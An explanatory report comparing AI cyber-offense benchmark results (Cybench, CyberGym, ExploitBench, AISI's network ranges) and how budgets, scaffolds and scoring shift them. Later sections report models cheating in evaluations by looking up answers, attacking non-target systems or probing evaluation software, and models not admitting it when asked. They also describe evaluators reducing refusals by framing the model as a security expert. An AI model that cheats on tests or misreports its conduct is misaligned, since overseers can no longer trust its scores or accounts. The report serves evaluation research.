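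GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

The gap disappeared in a November test by the Israeli company A Security, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each model powered A Security's four-agent system and followed up the same 100 leads in web applications with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, one flaw more than GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which each found 86%. The test included no Anthropic model, and because the models were given leads, they could skip much of the planning that long attacks require.

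## Benchmarks used by several evaluators

Several cyber benchmarks now appear in the reports of more than one evaluator, but the evaluators have often run different versions of them. Their results may therefore differ because the tests differ, which a shared benchmark should prevent.

### Cybench from 2024 to saturation

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 CTFs from four professional-level competitions and publishes the tasks and code. It measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In one task, a login page asks for a password and a one-time code. The agent has to notice that a file reveals the password, then exploit a programming error to get past the one-time code check.

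The agent had 15 steps per task and kept only the last three in memory. For most models, each step could use at most 6,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. That allowed at most 120,000 tokens per task, less than a twentieth of the smallest budget AISI now uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models, solving 7 of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first successful human team more than 11 minutes.

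Even in this first study, the ranking depended on the scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o tied at 17.5% with the standard agent, counting the best of three attempts. With a more flexible terminal, Claude rose to 20% and GPT-4o fell to 10%, though this meant only one more task solved for Claude and three fewer for GPT-4o.

Both government institutes adopted Cybench for testing models before release, and Anthropic used it in its system cards. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on 39 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, leaving out one task for technical and time reasons. Each model solved 22 tasks (56%) at least once. For the next generation, Anthropic reported the average success rate of a single attempt, which was 60% for Sonnet 4.5 and 82% for Opus 4.5. The rise from 56% for Sonnet 4 to 60% for Sonnet 4.5 understates the progress, because Sonnet 4 needed only one success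 in 30 attempts to be credited with a task.

By April 2026 Anthropic was running only 35 of the benchmark's 40 tasks, again for technical reasons. Mythos Preview solved all 35 in each of ten attempts. Anthropic did not say which five tasks it left out, so the result doesn't show whether the model could solve the hardest ones. If it had failed all five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full benchmark. The tasks were also two to four years old by then, and the model's training data may have included published solutions.

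Anthropic had also found that its grading program sometimes marked correct answers as wrong, and it warned that the corrected scores might not match earlier ones. According to a web page also titled *Cybench*, which transcribes Anthropic's chart of the older models' new scores, Opus 4.5 now scored 89% instead of 82%. The smaller set of tasks could explain this increase by itself. An average of 82% on 39 tasks is equivalent to solving 32 of them. The model's score on the remaining 35 would be 91% if it had always failed the four tasks that Anthropic dropped, and 80% if it had always solved them. The correction to the grading may therefore have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

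### Three scores for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic and CAISI both tested Opus 4 on Cybench. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, Opus 4 scored 46.9% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks AI benchmarks, lists Opus 4 at 38%. This figure seems to come from Cybench's public leaderboard, which makes it weaker evidence than Anthropic's and CAISI's results.

| Evaluator | Model | Tasks | Scoring | Score |
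|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 | One attempt | 17.5% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 39 | At least one success in 30 attempts | 56% |
| CAISI, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 40 | Probably the average of several attempts | 46.9% |
| TakeoverBench | Claude Opus 4 | Probably 40 | Not stated | 38% |
| CAISI, 2025 | GPT-5 | 40 | Probably the average of several attempts | 73.5% |
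| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 | Average success of a single attempt | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | Average of 30 attempts, corrected grading | 89% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 35 | Average of 10 attempts | 100% |

The difference in scoring rules could explain the whole gap between Anthropic's 56% and CAISI's 46.9%. CAISI probably averaged several attempts at each task, because 46.9% of 40 tasks is not a whole number. Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, which can only raise the score compared with averaging. If Opus 4 could solve the same 22 tasks in both evaluations and no others, CAISI's average would mean it succeeded in about 85% of its attempts at those tasks. That is plausible, because Cybench tasks seem to divide quite sharply into those a given model can do and those it cannot.

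Differences in set-up may also have contributed. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The same could be true of Cybench. Anthropic's system card does not give a single-attempt average for Opus 4, which would help to separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the set-up.

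A comparison between two models is more reliable if both scores come from the same evaluator. In CAISI's results, GPT-5 leads Opus 4 by 27 percentage points. Using Anthropic's score for Opus 4 instead would reduce the lead to 17 points.

Cheating is unlikely to explain GPT-5's lead. When CAISI searched its records of past test runs, it found three in which GPT-5 had looked up a Cybench answer online and none in which Opus 4 had. If the published score included all three runs and GPT-5 had one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, marking those runs as failures would lower its score by 7.5 points. The effect would be smaller if GPT-5 had more attempts per task.

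### CVE-Bench and CyberGym

In CAISI's table, GPT-5 has a large lead over Opus 4 on Cybench but not on CVE-Bench, a set of flaws in web applications, where GPT-5 scored 65.6% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. An agent passes a CVE-Bench task if it achieves any one of eight effects, such as reading protected files or gaining extra privileges.

OpenAI's CVE-Bench results are not comparable with CAISI's. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 public tasks and withholds both the description of the flaw and the source code. CAISI combines some of the public tasks with private ones and gives the agent the target's source code. Its search for cheating on CVE-Bench covered only 15 tasks. The benchmark's developers have also changed it to close loopholes in the scoring, as ddkang describes in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

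CyberGym, where agents have to reproduce known flaws, is better suited to comparison because evaluators usually run all 1,507 tasks and report the result of a single attempt at each. With that many tasks, chance typically moves a score by only about one percentage point. Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview, 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's later card for Opus 4.7 put Opus 4.6 at 74%, which is about 105 more tasks solved. If Mythos Preview's score would not have changed too, its lead over Opus 4.6 was 9 points rather than 16.

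CyberGym also no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely, so the highest score a model can reasonably get is about 95%. It suspects the real limit is lower, because the instructions do not make clear that the agent must trigger the described flaw rather than another. Leading models can crash the program in more than 95% of cases if any crash counts. This may be why Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GLM-5.3 all scored between 83% and 85%, even though Mythos 5 is far ahead of GLM-5.3 at exploit development.

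### ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench

ExploitBench still separates models that score close together on easier tests. In CAISI's results, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 38.1%. On CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 70.5% to 65.6%, but that lead could easily be due to chance. It is only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, which measures how much the difference typically varies by chance. Mythos Preview's lead on ExploitBench is more than ten times the standard error, which is too large to put down to chance.

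Scores on ExploitBench depend heavily on how evaluators combine attempts. OpenAI credits a model with everything it achieves against a flaw across five attempts, while Epoch AI averages the attempts. Suppose a model runs its own code in one attempt, which earns full credit, and reaches 4 of the 16 capabilities in each of the other four. OpenAI's rule gives it 100% for that flaw, while averaging gives it (100 + 4 × 25) / 5 = 40%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 100% under OpenAI's rule therefore can't be compared directly with CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview. CAISI also rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, AISI's testing software, and used an option that nudges the agent during the task.

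An agent passes an ExploitGym task only if it runs its own code by exploiting the given flaw. The 898 flaws come from Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. The developers of ExploitGym told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% could be exploited in this way in the default setting, which turns off standard defences. If OpenAI used that setting, Astra's score of 42.4% would mean it solved between 61% and 71% of the solvable tasks. Most of its failures may therefore have been on tasks that have no solution.

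Evaluators also use a language model to judge whether an attack on ExploitGym used the intended flaw. A strict judge would reject some working attacks that a lenient one would accept. OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra, and Z.ai lists 247 tasks (27.5%) for Mythos 5. These results may differ partly because of how strictly the attacks were judged.

Irregular told Epoch AI that different developers' published scores on CyScenarioBench, its private set of long attacks, are comparable. Such comparability is unusual. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Opus 4.8 16.6%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark (April 2026) completed none. The three Anthropic models rank in the same order on Anthropic's other cyber tests.

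Small score differences on CyScenarioBench mean little because there are so few attacks. Irregular used 13 when it tested GLM-5.3. With 13 attacks, completing one more attack in every run would raise a model's score by 7.7 points, slightly more than the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's 23% also isn't comparable with Opus 4.8's 16.6%, because the first is the share of attacks completed at least once (three of 13) and the second is the success rate for single runs.

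### Epoch AI's pooled index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. It includes all six benchmarks above, AISI's CTFs and ranges, OpenAI's in-house CTFs and ranges, and tests by Microsoft, Anthropic and the security company XBOW. Most measure exploit development, and only Microsoft's is mainly about defence.

Not every model has taken every test. Epoch AI's general method allows for this with the same kind of curve as CAISI's combined scale, but adds a term for the slope:

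score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. A model's estimated capability rises a lot if it does well on a benchmark where most other models did badly, but hardly changes if it does well on an easy one.

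This method can combine benchmarks with different scoring rules, such as OpenAI's CTFs, which use pass@12, and Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), which uses pass@8. A more generous rule makes a benchmark look easier, and the fitted value of D accounts for that. This adjustment works only if all the models took the benchmark under the same rule, so when OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set-up, Epoch AI treated the old and new results as coming from two benchmarks.

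Epoch AI handles saturation by dividing a benchmark's scores by the highest score it thinks a model can reach. It divides CyberGym scores by 0.95, so Mythos Preview's 83% becomes about 87%. For ExploitGym, it assumes that 65% of the tasks can be solved. Without this correction, a model that solved every solvable ExploitGym task would score only 65%. The 65% figure is uncertain, but Epoch AI found that any limit of 50% or more led to similar results. Rescaling cannot separate models that have all reached the limit, so the index also needs harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench.

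The index put the April version of Mythos Preview 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached that level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, so some people who called the two models equal may have been looking at results for that weaker version.

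Epoch AI measured both models against the same trend, so an error in the trend would move both estimates in the same direction. The overlap between the two intervals therefore does not mean that the models may be equally capable. The choice of benchmarks is a stronger reason for doubt. Much of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's smart-contract test. Anthropic uses the same general method to combine its internal benchmarks across many subjects, and warns that the result is sensitive to which benchmarks it includes.

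Gaps in the published results also limit the index. Epoch AI had to leave out the April version's success on Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, because AISI had not published the average number of steps. Epoch AI used only OpenAI's scores for CVE-Bench, so that benchmark helps to compare OpenAI's models with one another but not directly with Anthropic's.

### Estimates of growth in task length

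AISI tracks progress through time horizons, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 16 minutes of expert work for 80% reliability. To estimate the rate of growth, AISI assumes that the horizon of the best models has doubled at regular intervals:

length after t months = starting length × 2^(t/d),

where d is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated d at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7. An 8-month doubling time multiplies the length by 2.8 in a year, and a 4.7-month doubling time by 5.9. AISI's estimate of annual growth thus roughly doubled within three months.

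When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model is responsible for the faster estimate. But all these calculations use the same tasks and estimates of human working time, so they do not show whether a different set of cyber tasks would give the same result.

The closest outside check on AISI's cyber results comes from METR's software engineering tasks. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, similar to what it found on its own cyber tasks. This makes it less likely that the fast growth AISI measured is peculiar to its own tasks. A second set of cyber tasks would provide stronger support, because a model can improve at programming without improving equally at hacking.

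Lyptus Research's own study of cyber time horizons includes two public benchmarks with short tasks, InterCode-CTF and NL2Bash. According to Zhang and colleagues, the InterCode-CTF tasks took the benchmark's developers an average of 3.5 minutes. In NL2Bash, a model turns an instruction in ordinary language into a computer command. Short tasks are useful for measuring older models, which would fail almost everything in a harder set. They are of little use for measuring growth since Mythos Preview, which completes AISI's longest tasks every time. An estimate that depends heavily on short tasks and older models could differ from AISI's without contradicting it, because AISI's estimate of 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024.

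AISI also sets a deliberately low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task for every model, because the newest models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate their time horizons. The limit keeps comparisons over time fair, but the resulting time horizons understate what an attacker who pays for more tokens could get from the same model.

### What a shared benchmark leaves uncontrolled

When evaluators run the same tasks, readers can see where the results disagree and look for the reason. If Anthropic and CAISI had used only private tests on Opus 4, nobody would have known to ask why their results differed. A shared benchmark also gives evaluators the same definition of success, provided they keep the original grading.

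Evaluators who use the same benchmark can spend different amounts on running it. *Beyond Success Rate*, a study from July 2026, tested models on Cybench and found that the share of tasks they solved rose steadily with the cost limit. AISI found a similar pattern on its own tasks, where each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Each score applies to one budget, so two evaluators with different budgets can report different scores for the same model and both be right.

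Benchmark results also depend on the access evaluators have to a model. *Beyond Success Rate* has no Cybench result for Claude Fable 5 because the model refused the tasks. Zhang and colleagues encountered refusals in 2024 and reduced them by telling the model that it was a security expert taking part in a challenge.

Public tasks also let developers train for the test, and a high score from a system trained on similar tasks is weaker evidence of general hacking skill. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says his company's agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. He says such benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless" by late 2025. That is too strong for public benchmarks in general, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym have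 since revealed large differences between leading models.

A single organisation can control most of these conditions by keeping the tasks private and overseeing every run, much as Irregular does with CyScenarioBench. Outsiders then have to trust that organisation's account of the tasks and grading. According to Axios, US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Such a process could test every company's models under the same conditions, but academics would be unable to check the results.

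## How model version, budget and scoring change results

Even an organisation that controls its own tests can publish several results for the same model. AISI's figures for GPT-5.5 changed twice within a month of the model's release, though AISI used its own tasks and simulated network throughout.

### Reconciling AISI's results for GPT-5.5

AISI's results first appeared in OpenAI's system card of 23 April 2026. AISI published its own post on the model within two weeks. In a May post on time horizons, it gave a third figure for The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate network.

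| Document | Expert tasks, average success | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's system card | 66.7% ± 15.9 | 1 of 10 |
| AISI's post on GPT-5.5 | 71.4% ± 8.0 | 2 of 10 |
| AISI's May post on time horizons | Not given | 3 of 10 |

GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% on the expert tasks in both documents, with a margin of ±19.2 in the card and ±9.8 in AISI's post. The card probably gives 95% intervals and the post standard errors, since the ratio of the margins is 1.96, the number that converts a standard error into a 95% interval. The smaller margin therefore probably doesn't mean that the post's estimate is more precise.

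This is an inference from the numbers, but the card's pass@5 results support it. A pass@5 of 90.5% fits 19 tasks out of 21 solved at least once, and the 95% margin for that result is

1.96 × √(0.905 × 0.095 / 20) ≈ 12.9 percentage points,

which is the margin in the card. (Dividing by 20 instead of 21 is the usual correction for a small sample.) The same calculation for GPT-5.4, with 15 tasks out of 21, gives 19.8 points, and again the card has the same figure. On a common scale, then, the margins for GPT-5.5 are 15.9 and 15.7, and the second estimate is no more precise than the first.

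GPT-5.5's rise from 66.7% to 71.4% is a change from 70 to 75 successes in 105 attempts, five at each of 21 tasks. Neither OpenAI nor The Decoder, which summarised AISI's post, gives a reason. AISI probably didn't change the tasks or the grading for every model, because GPT-5.4's score stayed the same. It may have rerun GPT-5.5, replaced some faulty attempts or tested another checkpoint. A rerun alone could explain the rise, because the difference between two sets of 105 attempts has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points at this success rate.

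This small change helped to reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.5 had the second-highest average on the expert tasks, presumably behind Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had put at 73% earlier in April. In AISI's later post, GPT-5.5 was first with an average success rate of 71.4%, and Mythos Preview had fallen to 68.6%. GPT-5.4's pass@5 in OpenAI's card is also 71.4%, so readers could confuse the two metrics.

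AISI doesn't explain why the number of times GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones rose from one to two to three. If AISI ran ten new attempts each time, chance could explain the increase. A model that finishes the network in 20% of attempts would finish it one, two or three times in 77% of sets of ten attempts.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates. The simplest 95% interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with so few attempts. For one success in ten it runs from −9% to 29%, and a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p in n attempts, with z = 1.96, it is

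[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| Completions | Model | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's card | 2–40% |
| 2 of 10 | GPT-5.5 in AISI's post | 6–51% |
| 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5 in AISI's May post; first checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | Later checkpoint of Mythos Preview | 31–83% |

All three results for GPT-5.5 are compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from 11% to 40%. Even a result of three completions in ten attempts for one model and six in ten for another is weak evidence that the models differ. If two equally capable models made ten attempts each and had nine completions in total, the split would be at least that uneven 37% of the time. An evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60%.

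These intervals cover only chance variation between attempts on one network. They don't show how the model would do on another network, which might require different skills. *AgentCyberRange*, the academic study of simulated networks, also found that results varied a lot from run to run, so this variation isn't unique to AISI's range.

### The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview

In May 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and noted that anyone could use it. He based the comparison on AISI's evaluations of the two models (Schneier, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*).

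AISI's results at the time showed a near tie on both the expert tasks and The Last Ones, where each model completed about 22 of the 32 steps on average. But AISI had tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version on 7 April.

In its May post, AISI reported stronger results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, including the first completions of Cooling Tower, its industrial range. After that, a sceptic who cited the first set of results was comparing GPT-5.5 with an older checkpoint than the one in AISI's latest results.

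Ten attempts are too few for the range results alone to prove that the newer checkpoint was better than GPT-5.5. The large gap on ExploitBench is stronger evidence. Epoch AI adds that many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were nearly saturated, which would have hidden a difference even if everyone had used the right checkpoint.

Schneier's claim was also about discovering vulnerabilities, whereas AISI tests whether a model can find and exploit planted weaknesses. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but is unsure how much better it is at finding flaws for the same money. So Schneier could have been roughly right about discovery, even though the results he cited were out of date and did not test it directly.

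### Experiments with larger token budgets

AISI and Irregular tested how the budget affects results in an experiment that AISI published in March 2026. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released in November 2025 and on older ones. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action by the agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condensed the earlier history as an attempt went on.

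Both generations of models did better with more tokens, but the newer models gained more and could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was usual in the field. AISI could not say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from the scaffold. But it used the same type of scaffold for both generations, so the difference between them probably came from the models.

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, reaching 55% would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

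At the budgets AISI used, attempts cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's hardest tasks cost close to $100 per attempt. Few serious attackers would find that too much, so a small budget is hard to defend as a realistic limit on what they would spend.

AISI and Irregular also calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if a model succeeds in 10% of attempts at $4 each, each success costs $40. If a larger budget raises the success rate to 40% at $10 per attempt, the cost per success falls to $25. If a still larger budget raises the success rate only to 50% at $35 per attempt, the cost per success rises to $70. On difficult tasks, the measured cost per success also fell and then rose as the budget grew, because a very large budget pays to continue attempts in which the model has already made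 a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits an attacker who wants value for money, but it may be too low to show the most the model can do.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used AISI's runs of ten models on 71 short cyber tasks. Each model made five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens for each. They recorded how many tokens an attempt had used when it first succeeded, and so could calculate what the success rate would have been with any smaller budget. To see whether a model had reached its limit, they measured how fast its score was still rising at the end:

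rise per tenfold increase = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

A curve counted as flat if the gain was less than one percentage point. All ten models were still gaining more than that at 50 million tokens, so all their scores on the short tasks are lower bounds. On The Last Ones, where the limit was 100 million tokens, three of the five models tested were still improving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low level, and the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one.

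The token budget matters most for long attacks. AISI's July 2026 study found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million, as AISI did in some of its earlier runs, would have recorded no completions, even for Mythos Preview. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take humans longer also need more tokens. Across 78 of AISI's short tasks and 211 of METR's programming tasks, the smallest number of tokens that any agent needed grew by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 each time the human time doubled.

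The study also recalculated AISI's time horizons at 80% reliability. With a budget of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the leading models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubled every five months at the small budget would double about every three months at the large one.

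The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI's longest task takes only 12 hours, and AISI had to extend its fitted curve beyond that length. The estimated increase in the trend depends partly on the same extrapolation. The finding that the longer limit reveals more ability is much more certain than the size of the increase.

Larger budgets help more in some fields than in others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the usual maximum of 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by trying out an exploit. In a note, METR (2026) concludes that a plain score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that evaluators need a measure that includes spending when the returns are high. Returns are clearly high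 on cyber tasks, so evaluators need the second kind of measure there.

A larger budget may change models' scores more than their ranking. When AISI gave open-weight models twenty times as many tokens on its short tasks, their closest matches among closed models stayed the same. But decisions based on a fixed threshold depend on the score itself, so two careful evaluators could disagree only because one used a larger budget.

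### One long attempt or many short ones

Evaluators can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on several short ones. During a long attempt, an agent can keep using what it has found, such as a stolen password, whereas each new attempt starts without that information. No model has finished the network in The Last Ones on 10 million tokens, so three attempts with 10 million each are not equivalent to one with 30 million.

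Short attempts can still save evaluators money. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens for one model. A statistical fit to 20 runs that stopped at 1 million tokens could distinguish successive generations of models. But it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which evaluators need to know if they are worried about dangerous new abilities.

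The rules for submitting an answer can also affect the score. In AISI's cyber runs, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task and could continue if it had not. This is fairly realistic, since attackers can usually tell whether they have got in. McFadyen and colleagues compared runs with and without such feedback in other fields, but not on cyber tasks. On a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent works at a computer's command line, they found that feedback had no significant effect on eventual success.

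### How scoring changes the size of an improvement

The scoring rule affects both a model's score and how much better it seems than its predecessor. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 challenges at least once and GPT-5.4 solved 5, a 40% improvement. GPT-5.5's average success rate on a single attempt was 26%, almost three times GPT-5.4's 9%. The average success rate measures how reliably a model solves the challenges, while the count includes any challenge it solved even once.

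Giving partial credit also changes the results. On The Last Ones, the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed 69% of the steps on average, but finished the whole attack in only 30% of attempts. Counting steps is more useful for tracking progress because it shows differences between models that all fail to finish. The completion rate is more relevant to defenders, though an attacker might do damage partway through.

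A metric's name doesn't always make clear how an evaluator calculated it. OpenAI runs each CTF 16 times and reports pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". If this means that OpenAI picks the best 12 of the 16 attempts, any success among the 16 counts, and the result is pass@16. For a task that a model solves in 5% of attempts, pass@12 is 46% and pass@16 is 56%. OpenAI may mean something else, but the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

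### Scaffolds and refusals

The effects of budgets and scaffolds are hard to separate, because a model can use millions of tokens only if its scaffold keeps the attempt going. A limit on turns can make a score level off long before the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues warn that such a plateau may come from the test set-up rather than the model.

AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold lowers success rates, but it has not measured by how much. A scaffold that is better for one model may be worse for another. On Cybench, for example, Zhang and colleagues found that a more flexible terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not GPT-4o. In Project Naptime, Google researchers gave models tools such as a debugger and got far better results on one of Meta's benchmarks than Meta had. An evaluator who uses one standard scaffold for every model treats them alike, but may not get the best possible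 result for any of them. AISI has pointed out that a pass rate alone doesn't show how many more tasks a model could solve with further engineering.

Refusals lower a model's pass@5 more when they always fall on the same tasks than when they are random. Suppose a model would solve each task in a set on 60% of attempts but refuses one attempt in five at random. Its average falls to 48%, but its pass@5 falls only from 99% to 96%, because the model usually solves the task on another attempt. If it instead always refuses the same fifth of the tasks, extra attempts at those tasks don't help, and its pass@5 falls to 79%.

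Institutes usually try to remove refusals before testing. CAISI's experts used the launch version of GPT-5.5 and, when it refused, switched to the reduced-refusal version. In a later comparison of two cyber ranges, with 122 runs by seven models, AISI turned off the developers' cyber filters and gave the models the internet access that a capable human attacker would have.

### Cheating as a scoring problem

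Internet access makes a test more realistic, but it also lets a model look up the answer, as some models did in the CTF runs that CAISI reviewed.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports how often models try to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. It defines cheating as an action that breaks a task's rules or falls outside its scope, and that aims at a solution the task should not permit. Cheating can include searching for answers, attacking a system that is not the target or probing the evaluation software. AISI used a language model to check the record of each run. It tested this monitor on known examples and warned that the monitor may still miss some cases.

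All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which takes them from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of its 475 runs, a total that would be five runs for each of the 95 tasks in AISI's suite. More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI attributes the differences largely to how the developers trained them.

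These rates don't show how much cheating raised the scores. A model may try to cheat and fail, or solve the task properly later in the same run. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. Its tasks are also private, so a model is less likely to find the answers online than with a public CTF. Reviewers could still miss some cheating. AISI also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

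When evaluators find that a model cheated successfully, they still have to decide how to score the run. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 50 honestly and gets the flag in 10 others by cheating. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts the cheating as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 56% if the evaluator discards those ten runs. Counting it as failure may be unfair, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Discarding the runs is misleading if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do. Rerunning them without the shortcut is better, but AISI warns that this extra work slows evaluators down and can invalidate a whole evaluation. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in this way.

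Some cheating is evidence of skill. A model that breaks into a computer outside the task has shown some hacking ability even though it hasn't solved the task, whereas one that copies a walkthrough has shown little. Zero is the correct benchmark score for the break-in, but it leaves out the ability the model showed.

### The direction and size of each effect

The sizes below come from different models and tasks, so they cannot be added together or used to correct other scores.

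| Setting | Usual effect on the score | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint of the same model | Up | Mythos Preview went from 3 to 6 completions in 10 on The Last Ones, a difference that could be chance, and finished Cooling Tower for the first time |
| Larger token budget | Up | About 8% of AISI's short tasks needed more than 10 million tokens; the leading models' time horizon rose from about 2 to 14 hours between 2.5 and 50 million |
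| Any success in several attempts, instead of the average | Up | From 66.7% to 90.5% for GPT-5.5 on AISI's expert tasks; from 26% to 64% on CyScenarioBench |
| Credit for completed steps, instead of whole attacks | Up | From 30% to 69% for the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones |
| Feedback on whether an answer is right | Up or no clear change | Not measured on cyber tasks |
| Different scaffold | Up or down | On Cybench, up 2.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and down 7.5 for GPT-4o |
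| Refusals counted as failures | Down | No separate measurement for AISI's or CAISI's tests |
| Undetected cheating | Up | Unknown; AISI detected attempts in 7.8–14.1% of runs, but knows of no inflated result among those it published |

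## Academic studies of autonomous exploitation and attempts to check them

In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign reported in three papers that GPT-4 could break into websites and exploit real software flaws without human help. Researchers still cite the papers, but critics objected that the group kept its prompts and code private, which makes the results hard to check.

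A published result can fail in three ways. Other researchers may be unable to rerun it, or they may rerun it and find that the score measures something other than the claimed skill. The result may also be correct but hold only for the targets and models in the study. Critics of the Illinois papers often raised these objections together, although evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### The Illinois studies of 2024

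Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, built test websites with 15 vulnerabilities. They gave GPT-4 a browser, a command line, a detailed prompt and six public documents on web hacking, but did not tell it which vulnerability to look for. It had five ten-minute attempts at each. GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 vulnerabilities (73.3%) and in 42.7% of individual attempts. GPT-3.5 exploited one vulnerability, and eight open models exploited none. In one of the harder attacks, GPT-4 had to work out the structure of a hidden database with almost no feedback from the site, then extract a username and password.

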